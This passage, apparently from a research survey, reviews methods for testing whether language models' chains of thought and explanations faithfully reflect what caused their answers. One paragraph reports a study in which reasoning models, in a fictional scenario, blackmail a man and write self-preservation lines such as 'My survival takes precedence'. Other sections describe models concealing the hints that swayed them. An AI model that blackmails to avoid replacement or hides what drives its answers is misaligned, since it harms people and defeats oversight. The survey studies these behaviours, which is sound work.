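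The older and less capable GPT-3.5 had the highest scores on both sets of questions, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored higher still on social bias, at 0.81. These results seem to conflict with Siegel and colleagues' finding that larger models do better. The choice of questions is probably one reason, since concealed refusals were more common in GPT-4o's explanations than in GPT-3.5's. On the five bias questions with a clear right answer, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude all scored 0.95, which fits the suggestion that faithful explanations are easy when there is one natural way to answer.

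The method depends heavily on GPT-4o, which sometimes makes mistakes. In one question, it changed a person's gender when it was supposed to change only their race. The method also changes one concept at a time, so it can miss concepts that can replace one another. It also needs many responses, with 14,900 from each model for the 30 bias questions.

### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

When GPT-4o rewrites a question, nobody can be sure that it made the right changes. Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by generating the texts from a causal model they wrote themselves. In this model, equations set each concept's value from the concepts that influence it, plus random noise. GPT-4o then turns the values into a text at temperature zero, following a template and a description of the supposed writer.

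To create a *structural counterfactual*, the program keeps the noise, the template and the description, changes one concept, and recalculates everything that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again. In the dataset of job applications, for example, gender influences education and work experience, so changing the gender may also change the candidate's degree. As with Beckers's applicant, whose savings rise with their income, the result shows how the model would treat the person if their circumstances had been different from the start. *Walk the Talk?* instead holds the other concepts fixed.

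Toker and colleagues built three datasets to score eight methods for explaining a model from outside. The datasets cover job applications, interviews about the risk of violence against nurses, and forum posts describing symptoms. One measure, *order-faithfulness*, is the share of comparisons in which a method puts two changes in the right order. Suppose changes to income, credit history and postcode have effects on rejection of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, and a method gives them importance scores of 9, 2 and 5. The method orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its order-faithfulness is 0.67. The importance scores can be on any scale because only their order matters.

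For explanations of single predictions, the best method averaged 0.74 across five models, where guessing would be right about half the time. This method finds a similar text that already has the changed concept and compares the model's outputs for the two texts. Having a language model rewrite the text scored only 0.49, although it had beaten matching on an earlier benchmark that used hand-edited texts as its reference. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, but that those edits may not reflect how the data arose.

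This is a reason to be cautious about edits by language models, but it does not show that the edits in *Walk the Talk?* were wrong, because they had a different purpose. Toker and colleagues also did not score models' own explanations. A tester could score them with the same datasets by ranking the concepts by how often a model cites them.

### Planted hints

A tester who suspects a particular hidden influence can add it to the prompt as a hint, such as an expert's opinion, a mark beside one of the options, or an answer in the prompt's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the tester has found an unstated influence. Turpin and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues did so with reasoning models in 2025.

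In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the usual result with three small models. At least 80% of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer did not mention the hint. A language model judged whether each chain mentioned it. Compared with human judgements, the model identified only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The missed and false mentions partly cancel out, so the overall rate may be roughly right even though the individual verdicts are unreliable.

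Zaman and Srivastava argue that such results do not show chains of thought to be unfaithful, because a short text cannot include everything that influenced an answer. A missing hint may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. To test this, they sampled many chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer from three small models. When the hint was a professor's opinion and they sampled 16 chains, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or marks beside the options, sampling more chains made little difference to this chance for any of the three.

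The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most chains could still omit the hint. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 chains would do so 89% of the time, but a user who read a single chain would usually see no mention. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint does not prove that the reasons in the text had no effect. But the text still leaves out something that influenced the answer, and an applicant who was refused because of a planted opinion would want to know about it.

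The result also depends on which text the tester reads. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, which users may not see, before the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
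| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A tester who read only the answers would find about two thirds of these influences unstated, compared with about one eighth for a tester who read the chains of thought. The second figure may be too low, because the study counted keywords, and a chain of thought can contain a reference to a hint without any statement that the hint affected the answer.

### Training models to score better

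Cheah and colleagues tried to improve the explanations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many explanations and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They inserted either random words or opinions, such as a teacher's belief about the right answer. They then rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not.

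For inserted random words, the phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still didn't mention the influential words. For inserted opinions, the paper gives the same scores for both kinds of training, 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. That may be a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

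These scores can't be compared with those of Siegel and colleagues, because Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that half the insertions changed the answer. The concise loan model described earlier has a phi-CCT of 0.41 on balanced data. If only a tenth of the changes altered the answer, its phi-CCT would be 0.28, even though it would mention influential facts and other facts each at the same rate as before.

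The improvement carried over to new datasets but only weakly to new kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on opinions, while Qwen showed no such transfer. Training on opinions did not carry over to random words. A bank that trained its loan model this way could not assume that the model's explanations would now mention the postcode when it affected a decision.

Some of the gain may also have come from changes in the model's decisions. Cheah and colleagues used the original model's answers to identify which insertions were influential, and did not update this list as training changed the model. Its decisions could have shifted towards the list without its explanations becoming more accurate. The explanations also became shorter, which avoids false mentions but may leave out context that a human reviewer needs. A bank that trains on a score like this should measure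 influence again on the finished model, using kinds of change not used in training.

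## Changing the written reasoning or the model's internal state

When a model reasons before it answers, the bank can leave the application alone and change the reasoning. Suppose the loan model writes the following and then rejects the applicant:

*The applicant earns 20,000 a year, and the repayments come to 7,200. That is 36% of income. The applicant cannot afford this loan.*

The last sentence could have caused the rejection, but the model can still read the application when it answers, and it might have rejected the applicant whatever it had written. If C is the chain of thought, the equations are

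C = g(X, U₁)

Y = f(X, C, U₂)

so the application (X) can affect the answer (Y) directly as well as through the text. To find out whether the text matters, a tester changes C, keeps X the same and sees whether Y changes.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests of this kind:

- Early answering: cut the reasoning off after a sentence and ask for the answer immediately.
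- Adding mistakes: put an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing: reword the reasoning, in case the model has hidden information in its choice of words.
- Filler tokens: replace the reasoning with dots, in case the model benefits only from the extra computation.

The first two tests look for *post-hoc reasoning*, which a model writes after reaching its conclusion. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the testers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, 4.67%.

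The model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters. The table gives results for four of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The two scores are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the testers cut or corrupted the reasoning.

| Questions | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
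| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra and the logic problems, but hardly at all for easy science. On the logic problems, the reasoning barely improved its accuracy. Dots did not improve accuracy on any task, and rewording made little difference, so the improvement seems to come from the content of the text. Zaman and Srivastava count a chain of thought as faithful if replacing all of it with a single set of dots changes the answer, so a chain can pass this test without mentioning a hint that influenced it.

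Larger models relied less on their reasoning for most tasks. A capable model may not need to write out the steps of an easy question, so a low score can indicate ability. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reflects this possibility. Lanham and colleagues also point out that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. If the low income led the model to decide on rejection before it wrote that the income is low, deleting that sentence doesn't change the answer, even though the sentence gives the real reason.

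### RFEval's two conditions

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, require more than a changed answer. They plant a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They call the answer that a piece of text supports its *stance*, and set two conditions:

- *Stance consistency* (χ): each part of the output supports the same answer as the text before it, or explicitly identifies what was wrong with that text. The parts are the reasoning, the explanation if there is one, and the final answer.
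- *Causal influence* (κ): the planted argument changes the stance of the model's reasoning or of its answer.

If o is the original output and o′ is the output after planting, the model's reasoning is faithful when

χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1

The benchmark counts only cases in which the planted argument and the original reasoning support different answers. Otherwise, an unchanged answer wouldn't show whether the model had used the planted argument. A case would count if the loan model's original reasoning and answer both favoured rejection and the bank planted an argument that the applicant could afford the loan.

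| How the model continues | Answer | Consistent? | Influence? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the planted argument | Approve | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Accepts the planted argument | Reject, without saying why | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Argues for rejection and ignores the planted argument | Reject | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Points out the planted mistake | Reject | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

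The last verdict is hard to accept, because a bank would want its model to catch mistakes and say so. The verdict follows from the definition of causal influence, which compares only the stances before and after. Most failures came from inconsistency after the planting, so this problem probably affects only a minority of them.

OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments, and GPT-5 screened them, leaving 7,186 problems in seven areas. Han and colleagues tested 12 open models at temperature zero and used o3 to identify the stances. The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Qwen3-32B did best, with 73% of its outputs faithful, compared with 28% for gpt-oss-120b and 26% for Magistral-Small. Average faithfulness was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal decisions (70%). In mathematics, a model has to fix an error to reach the right answer, and models often did so without mentioning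 it.

Training affected the faithfulness score more than model size did. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the score from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and the right format, whether or not the reasoning leads to the answer. Once they allowed for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09 and not statistically significant.

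This method requires editing the model's reasoning, which many companies don't let users do. When the testers instead pasted the argument into a conversation, models often treated it as the user's. Even with full access, testers are planting an argument that the model didn't produce itself. A changed answer therefore shows that the model responds to such text, but not that its original reasoning produced its original answer.

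### Reasoning about causes, and causing the answer

A model can understand what causes what even if its written steps have no effect on its answers. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, test only the understanding. One of their problems uses the rule that a number is divisible by 6 if it is divisible by both 2 and 3. For the numbers from 1 to 400, they calculate the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency for divisibility by 3 (x) as a cause of divisibility by 6 (y):

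PN = [P(y) − P(y if not x)] / P(x and y) = (66 − 0) / 66 = 1

PS = [P(y if x) − P(y)] / P(neither x nor y) = (200 − 66) / 267 ≈ 0.50

We can use counts instead of probabilities here because every term has the same denominator, 400. Any number divisible by 6 would stop being divisible by 6 if it were not divisible by 3. Of the 267 numbers not divisible by 3, the 134 even ones would become divisible by 6 if they were divisible by 3.

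González and Nori then asked models about each number, both as it is and as if it were divisible by 3, and calculated the same probabilities from the answers. GPT-4's answers gave 0.984 and 0.505. On two harder problems, none of the three models tested (GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) matched both probabilities. These models are now old, and the estimates are sensitive to small errors. When the researchers randomly altered about 5% of the correct hypothetical answers, the estimated necessity fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9.

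The test cannot show whether GPT-4 produced its answers by applying the rule or by dividing by 6. A tester could check whether the model's steps cause its answer by writing "12 is not divisible by 3" into its reasoning and seeing whether the model then denies that 12 is divisible by 6.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply the two probabilities to a model's own steps, to find those it can drop. They start with a chain of thought that leads to the correct answer and treat it as sufficient. They then replace one step, have a model write the rest several times, and use another model to judge the results. If the full chain always succeeds, the step's probability of necessity and sufficiency is

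PNS = 1 − P(correct answer after the replacement)

The method drops steps that score below a chosen threshold. On school mathematics problems, it cut one Qwen model's solutions from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on average, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. This rise in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the method uses the correct answers to choose the steps. But when DeepSeek-V3 was given shortened solutions as examples, it used 77% fewer words on a set of new, harder problems, and its accuracy rose from 93% to 96%.

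A bank has no list of correct loan decisions, so it would have to test whether a reasoning step is necessary for the model's original answer. It would also need to avoid assuming that the model never used a step just because the model can replace it.

Testing for necessity can also identify words in an explanation that had no effect on the answer. In *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) train classifiers to highlight the words behind their answers. They score each highlighted word by its probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) with the others held fixed, then take the geometric mean, so a single word with a PNS of zero makes the whole score zero. They ran a simulation with three features, one of which was a noisy copy of another and had no effect on the label. The two real causes predicted the label as well as all three features did, but the PNS score,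 which they estimated by its lower bound, was higher for the two causes.

For the loan model that ignores credit history, this score would be 0 for "the income is low and the credit history is short", although the probability difference for the whole reason is 0.53. But the score is too strict when either fault alone is enough to cause a rejection. In the original example, removing both faults lowers the probability of rejection by 0.85, but the score would be only 0.05, assuming neither fault ever prevents a rejection.

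### When the model repairs the damage

Suppose the bank changes "36% of income" to "12% of income" in the loan model's reasoning. The model continues, "Wait, 7,200 out of 20,000 is 36%", and rejects the applicant as before. The unchanged answer does not show that the percentage made no difference, because the model restored it before answering. Even without a written correction, the model could have recalculated the figure or rejected the applicant for some other reason.

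Models often recover from changes to their written reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. The seven types of edit included a false mathematical fact, a wrong step, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models then continued eight times from each edit, and in most settings they nearly always got the right answer in at least five of the eight. Larger models recovered more often, and early edits did more harm. Every model had already solved all the problems, so recovery is probably less common on harder ones.

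Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", helped the models recover. Paraphrasing removed many of these expressions and reduced accuracy even though it kept the content. A fall in accuracy after rewording therefore does not prove that a model was hiding information in its wording. Recovery also required more reasoning, and irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple its length.

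Newer models are better at finding mistakes, which makes corruption tests harder to interpret. In a test by von Recum and colleagues, GPT-4 found the first error in a chain of arithmetic 44% of the time, and o3 found it 91% of the time. A newer model could rely on its reasoning more than an older one and still change its answer less often after an edit, because it notices the inserted mistake.

The bank should therefore read the continuations to see whether the model follows the edit, corrects it or ignores it. A correction shows at least that the model was reading its reasoning. Even when the answer changes, the original step may not have mattered, because a planted mistake may override the considerations the model would otherwise have used.

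### Resampling a sentence

Another way to test a sentence is to delete it and let the model write a different one. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for each sentence of 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which averaged 144 sentences each. They ran the model 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it. The model often replaced the deleted sentence with a similar one, so they kept only the runs in which the replacement had a different meaning. They measured a sentence's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers with and without it.

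In one problem, the model had to work out how many bits (binary digits) are needed to write the base-16 number 66666 in binary. At first it reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching 19 rose sharply.

Early answering didn't show that sentence 13 was important, because the model had decided on the calculation but not yet done it. In general, early answering made calculations look most important, while resampling identified plans and changes of direction as important. For a loan decision, a sentence like "Let me check whether the repayments are affordable" could matter more than the arithmetic after it.

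Resampling doesn't prevent the model from bringing an idea back later. Suppose the loan model rejects the applicant 95% of the time when it writes "the applicant cannot afford this loan". After the bank removes the sentence, the model makes the same point later in 80% of runs and still rejects the applicant in 95% of those runs. In the other 20%, where the model doesn't repeat the point, it rejects the applicant half the time. The overall rejection rate therefore falls only to 86%.

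In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly and count how many attempts it takes to keep an idea out, which they call its *resilience*. They then measure the sentence's effect using only the runs in which the idea never returns. This comes closer to removing the idea, but runs that never mention affordability may also be more lenient in other ways, which could explain some of the fall from 95% to 50%.

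They applied the method to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which models blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. The models wrote sentences that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The result is evidence against the *statement* of self-preservation as a cause, but a model could still respond to the threat of replacement without writing about it. Testing that would require removing the threat from the scenario.

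Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail had little effect, as did sentences copied from other models or other runs. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A handwritten edit that doesn't change the answer is therefore weak evidence that the edit's content doesn't matter.

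Resampling can trace an influence that the text never mentions. For 40 questions, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a professor's wrong hint, moved it sentence by sentence into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. So the hint had influenced many small choices in the text. The bank could test the postcode's influence this way by placing reasoning written for one postcode under an otherwise identical application with a different one.

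### Erasing the knowledge behind a step

Deleting a sentence from the written reasoning doesn't change what the model learned in training. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) try to remove that knowledge as well. They adjust the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, until the model is less likely to generate a given step. They then ask the question again, have the model answer without writing out its reasoning, and count the original chain of thought as faithful if erasing at least one of its steps this way changes the answer.

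The experiment covered four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, using only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning. Between 22% and 71% of chains of reasoning passed, depending on the model and the questions. Unlearning changed more answers than adding mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. After unlearning, the models' new reasoning usually supported a different answer too.

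Erasing one fact can damage others. The researchers asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same set, and between 0.5% and 5% of those answers changed on average. Even small rates matter because a chain passes if erasing any one of its steps changes the answer. With five steps and a 4% chance of an accidental change at each, about 18% of chains would pass by accident if the chances were independent. General test scores hardly changed, so serious damage is unlikely, but accidental changes may still account for part of the pass rate.

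Tutek and colleagues describe the pass rate as a lower bound on faithfulness. A chain can fail the test because the unlearning didn't work, because the model could reach the answer another way, or because the explanation was unfaithful. So the method reduces the problem of repair but does not solve it.

The altered model also answers without writing any reasoning, so a pass shows that the step described knowledge the model uses, but not that writing the step caused the answer. People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the step's measured effect.

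### Removing internal features

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervene on a model's internal state as it answers. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the numbers in that state as a combination of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The model answers each question once directly and once after a chain of thought, and the researchers record which features are active both times, just as it gives its answer. They then remove these shared features from the direct run and measure

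Δp = p(answer) − p(answer without the shared features)

A large Δp means that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the reasoning. The tests covered four sets of questions and five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Removing the shared features usually lowered the answer's probability substantially, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect.

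However, the amount of overlap was a poor guide to the size of the effect. When the researchers split the cases at the median of each measure, 54% of those with high overlap also had a high causal effect, compared with 50% of cases in general, a relative increase of only 8%. A bank that only found the same concepts active during the explanation and the answer would have learned very little about whether those concepts affected the answer.

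The effect also depended on which layer the researchers intervened on. It usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the highest value or the average across layers. The highest value is easier to inflate, because a tester who tries every layer will find some large values by chance.

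Some shared features with large effects did not match anything in the written reasoning. The method also removes all the shared features together, so a large Δp does not show that any particular stated reason mattered. To test "because the income is low", the bank would have to find the features that represent low income, remove only those, and check that the model could still read the rest of the application.

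## Using a stated reason to predict answers to changed questions

If the loan model rejected an applicant because of low income, someone who knows the reason should be better at predicting its decisions on similar applicants than someone who knows only the decision. A tester can therefore measure how much a stated reason improves a reader's predictions. These predictions can use whether the explanation says a fact helped or hurt the applicant, whereas scores that correlate a fact's mention with its effect use only whether the explanation names the fact.

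### Counterfactual simulatability

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this idea to free-text explanations. They measured *counterfactual simulatability*, or whether people can use an explanation to infer the model's answers to changed versions of the question. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that penguins can't fly, the explanation has misled the reader.

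In the experiments, language models wrote six or ten related questions for each explanation. Readers then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. *Simulation precision* is the share of implied answers that match the model's actual answers. In one mismatch, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't often eat pork. This implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it is not.

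On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would be right about half the time. Explanations written before the answer were no better than those written after it. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01), although the raters agreed moderately well (0.39).

A high precision score may reflect an easy set of questions. A reader who knows that pork is uncommon in Morocco, for example, might predict many of GPT-4's answers without seeing any explanation.

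### How much an explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, corrected for this by having a predictor guess each answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is the *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so the NSG is 0.33. A negative score means the explanations made predictions worse. The formula has the same form as Cheng's causal power, but here the cause is showing the explanation to the predictor and the effect is a correct prediction. The NSG therefore measures the explanation's effect on the predictor, not the stated reason's effect on the model's answer.

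The experiment used seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Eighteen models from five families answered questions with two possible answers and explained each answer. The changed questions were other cases from the same datasets. Except in the moral dilemmas, they differed from the original question in at most two features. There were 7,000 pairs of questions, and five language models predicted the answers to the changed questions. The table gives the predictors' average results for five of the 18 models.

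| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 66% | 70% | 0.11 | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 81% | 0.35 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 82% | 0.35 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 81% | 0.28 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 80% | 0.28 | 8% |

Explanations helped predict the answers of all 18 models, with NSGs from 0.11 to 0.37. Tiny models did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend with size.

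Even with explanations, the predictors were wrong in 18% to 30% of cases. Some errors were unavoidable because the models' answers were partly random. But a predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B, about two and a half times the NSG measured with the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This label is too strong for some explanations, because all five predictors might have been wrong without them too, but it clearly fits others. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve.

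The NSG also varied widely between subjects. It averaged 0.43 for diabetes but only 0.06 for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations lowered accuracy and gave it an NSG of −0.30. A bank should therefore measure the gain on its own loan decisions instead of relying on an average from other fields.

The predictors had a bias that made explanations look more informative. Without an explanation, they often expected the answer to change when the question did. Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 20% after reading the explanation. Any text that defended the original answer might have produced some of this reduction, whether or not it described how the model decided. The two strongest predictors had less of this bias, and explanations removed just under a quarter of their errors, compared with about a third for the other three.

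The gain also depends heavily on the kind of change. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* rewarded models for reasoning that helped another model predict their answers. Prediction accuracy rose by 35 points when the change removed a planted hint, but by only 2 points for more varied changes to the question.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help as much as the model's own. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table compares the NSGs for the top models in each family.

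| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The changed question gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer after reading GPT-5.2's explanation, but got it wrong after reading Claude's.

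The models' own explanations improved predictions more than borrowed ones in every family, so they contain some information specific to the model. But the borrowed explanations provided about nine tenths of the gain. This could be because the models decide in similar ways, or because any defence of the original answer corrects the predictors' bias. The comparison cannot separate these possibilities.

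Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about itself that outside observers lack, but the advantage does not establish this. Suppose one loan model relies mostly on income and another mostly on credit history, and both reject the same applicant. Each is likely to cite whichever factor it has learned to associate with bad loans. The first model's explanation will then predict that model's decisions better than the second model's explanation does, even if neither model can observe how it decides. The second model was also explaining its own answer and had never studied the first model.

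The comparison is fairer when the outsider has the same evidence. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 runs. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

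Other studies disagree about privileged access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that trained models explained their own internal processes better than other models did, including more capable ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the tests it examined, a simple classifier given only a numerical encoding of the input did as well as the model's reports about itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but not universal or reliable. A bank that wants to know whether income made a difference doesn't need to settle this, because a model could correctly report that it usually rejects low-income applicants even if it learned this the way an outsider could.

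### Feature rankings and free-text rationales

Explanations can also come from a program that ranks parts of the input by their measured influence on the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared these with explanations the models wrote themselves. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A program altered parts of each passage, measured how the answer changed, and put the most influential sentence or word into a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with and without the explanation.

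| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Ranked evidence reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

The reasoning probably helped mostly because it contained information about the passage. In both examples that Hong and Roth print, it directly addresses the new question GPT-5-mini had to answer. Llama's reasoning also raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when it was used to predict the other two models' answers, compared with 24.0 points for Llama's own answers. Hong and Roth likewise conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, not about the model.

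Mayne and colleagues found the opposite order for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to users were more useful than their chains of thought. The chains of thought were more than five times as long as the explanations, and the questions did not depend on a shared passage. A bank therefore can't assume that the longest explanation is the most useful.

### "I would have answered differently if..."

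A model can also make the prediction itself. The rejected applicant might ask what would have changed the decision, and the loan model might reply, "I would have approved the loan if the income had been 90,000." The bank can check this by sending the changed application in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models in this way on income, house prices and heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could get a model's answer for every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per dataset. This showed them exactly which changes would have altered its answer. They used three measures:

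- **Validity.** The share of proposed changes that do alter the answer.
- **Excess distance.** How much further a valid change goes than the smallest change that would have worked.
- **Exact match.** The share of proposals that are a smallest possible change.

Distance here is *Gower's distance*, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. Suppose incomes range from 10,000 to 110,000 and credit histories from 0 to 20 years, and an applicant has an income of 20,000 and a one-year history. The model proposes 90,000 and 15 years, a distance of (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. If the nearest combination it approves is 40,000 and 5 years, at a distance of 0.2, the excess is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

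When the researchers asked for a change that would alter the answer, nearly all the proposed changes did so, but most were much larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest such change, most proposals did not alter the answer. The table gives the results for o3, with excess distance calculated only for valid changes.

| Dataset | Validity, any change | Excess distance | Validity, smallest change | Excess distance |
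|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

When the researchers asked o3 what would put a house above $1.5 million, it often chose the highest possible value for every feature. Across all the models and datasets, exact matches rose from 3% to only 15% when they asked for the smallest change.

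The failures likely occurred because the models did not try to predict their own answers. None of 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning addressed how it would answer the changed case. Instructing it to consider this raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Unstable answers do not explain the failures, since 91% of the failed changes in a check with Llama 3.3 70B still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic does not explain them either, since o3 always identified the closest of four cases when asked.

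In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, described in the first section, ten Llama and Qwen models edited film reviews and short descriptions. The table gives the share of valid edits, averaged over three ways of asking.

| Task and family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 12% | 87% |
| Descriptions, Llama | 20% | 89% |
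| Descriptions, Qwen | 51% | 94% |

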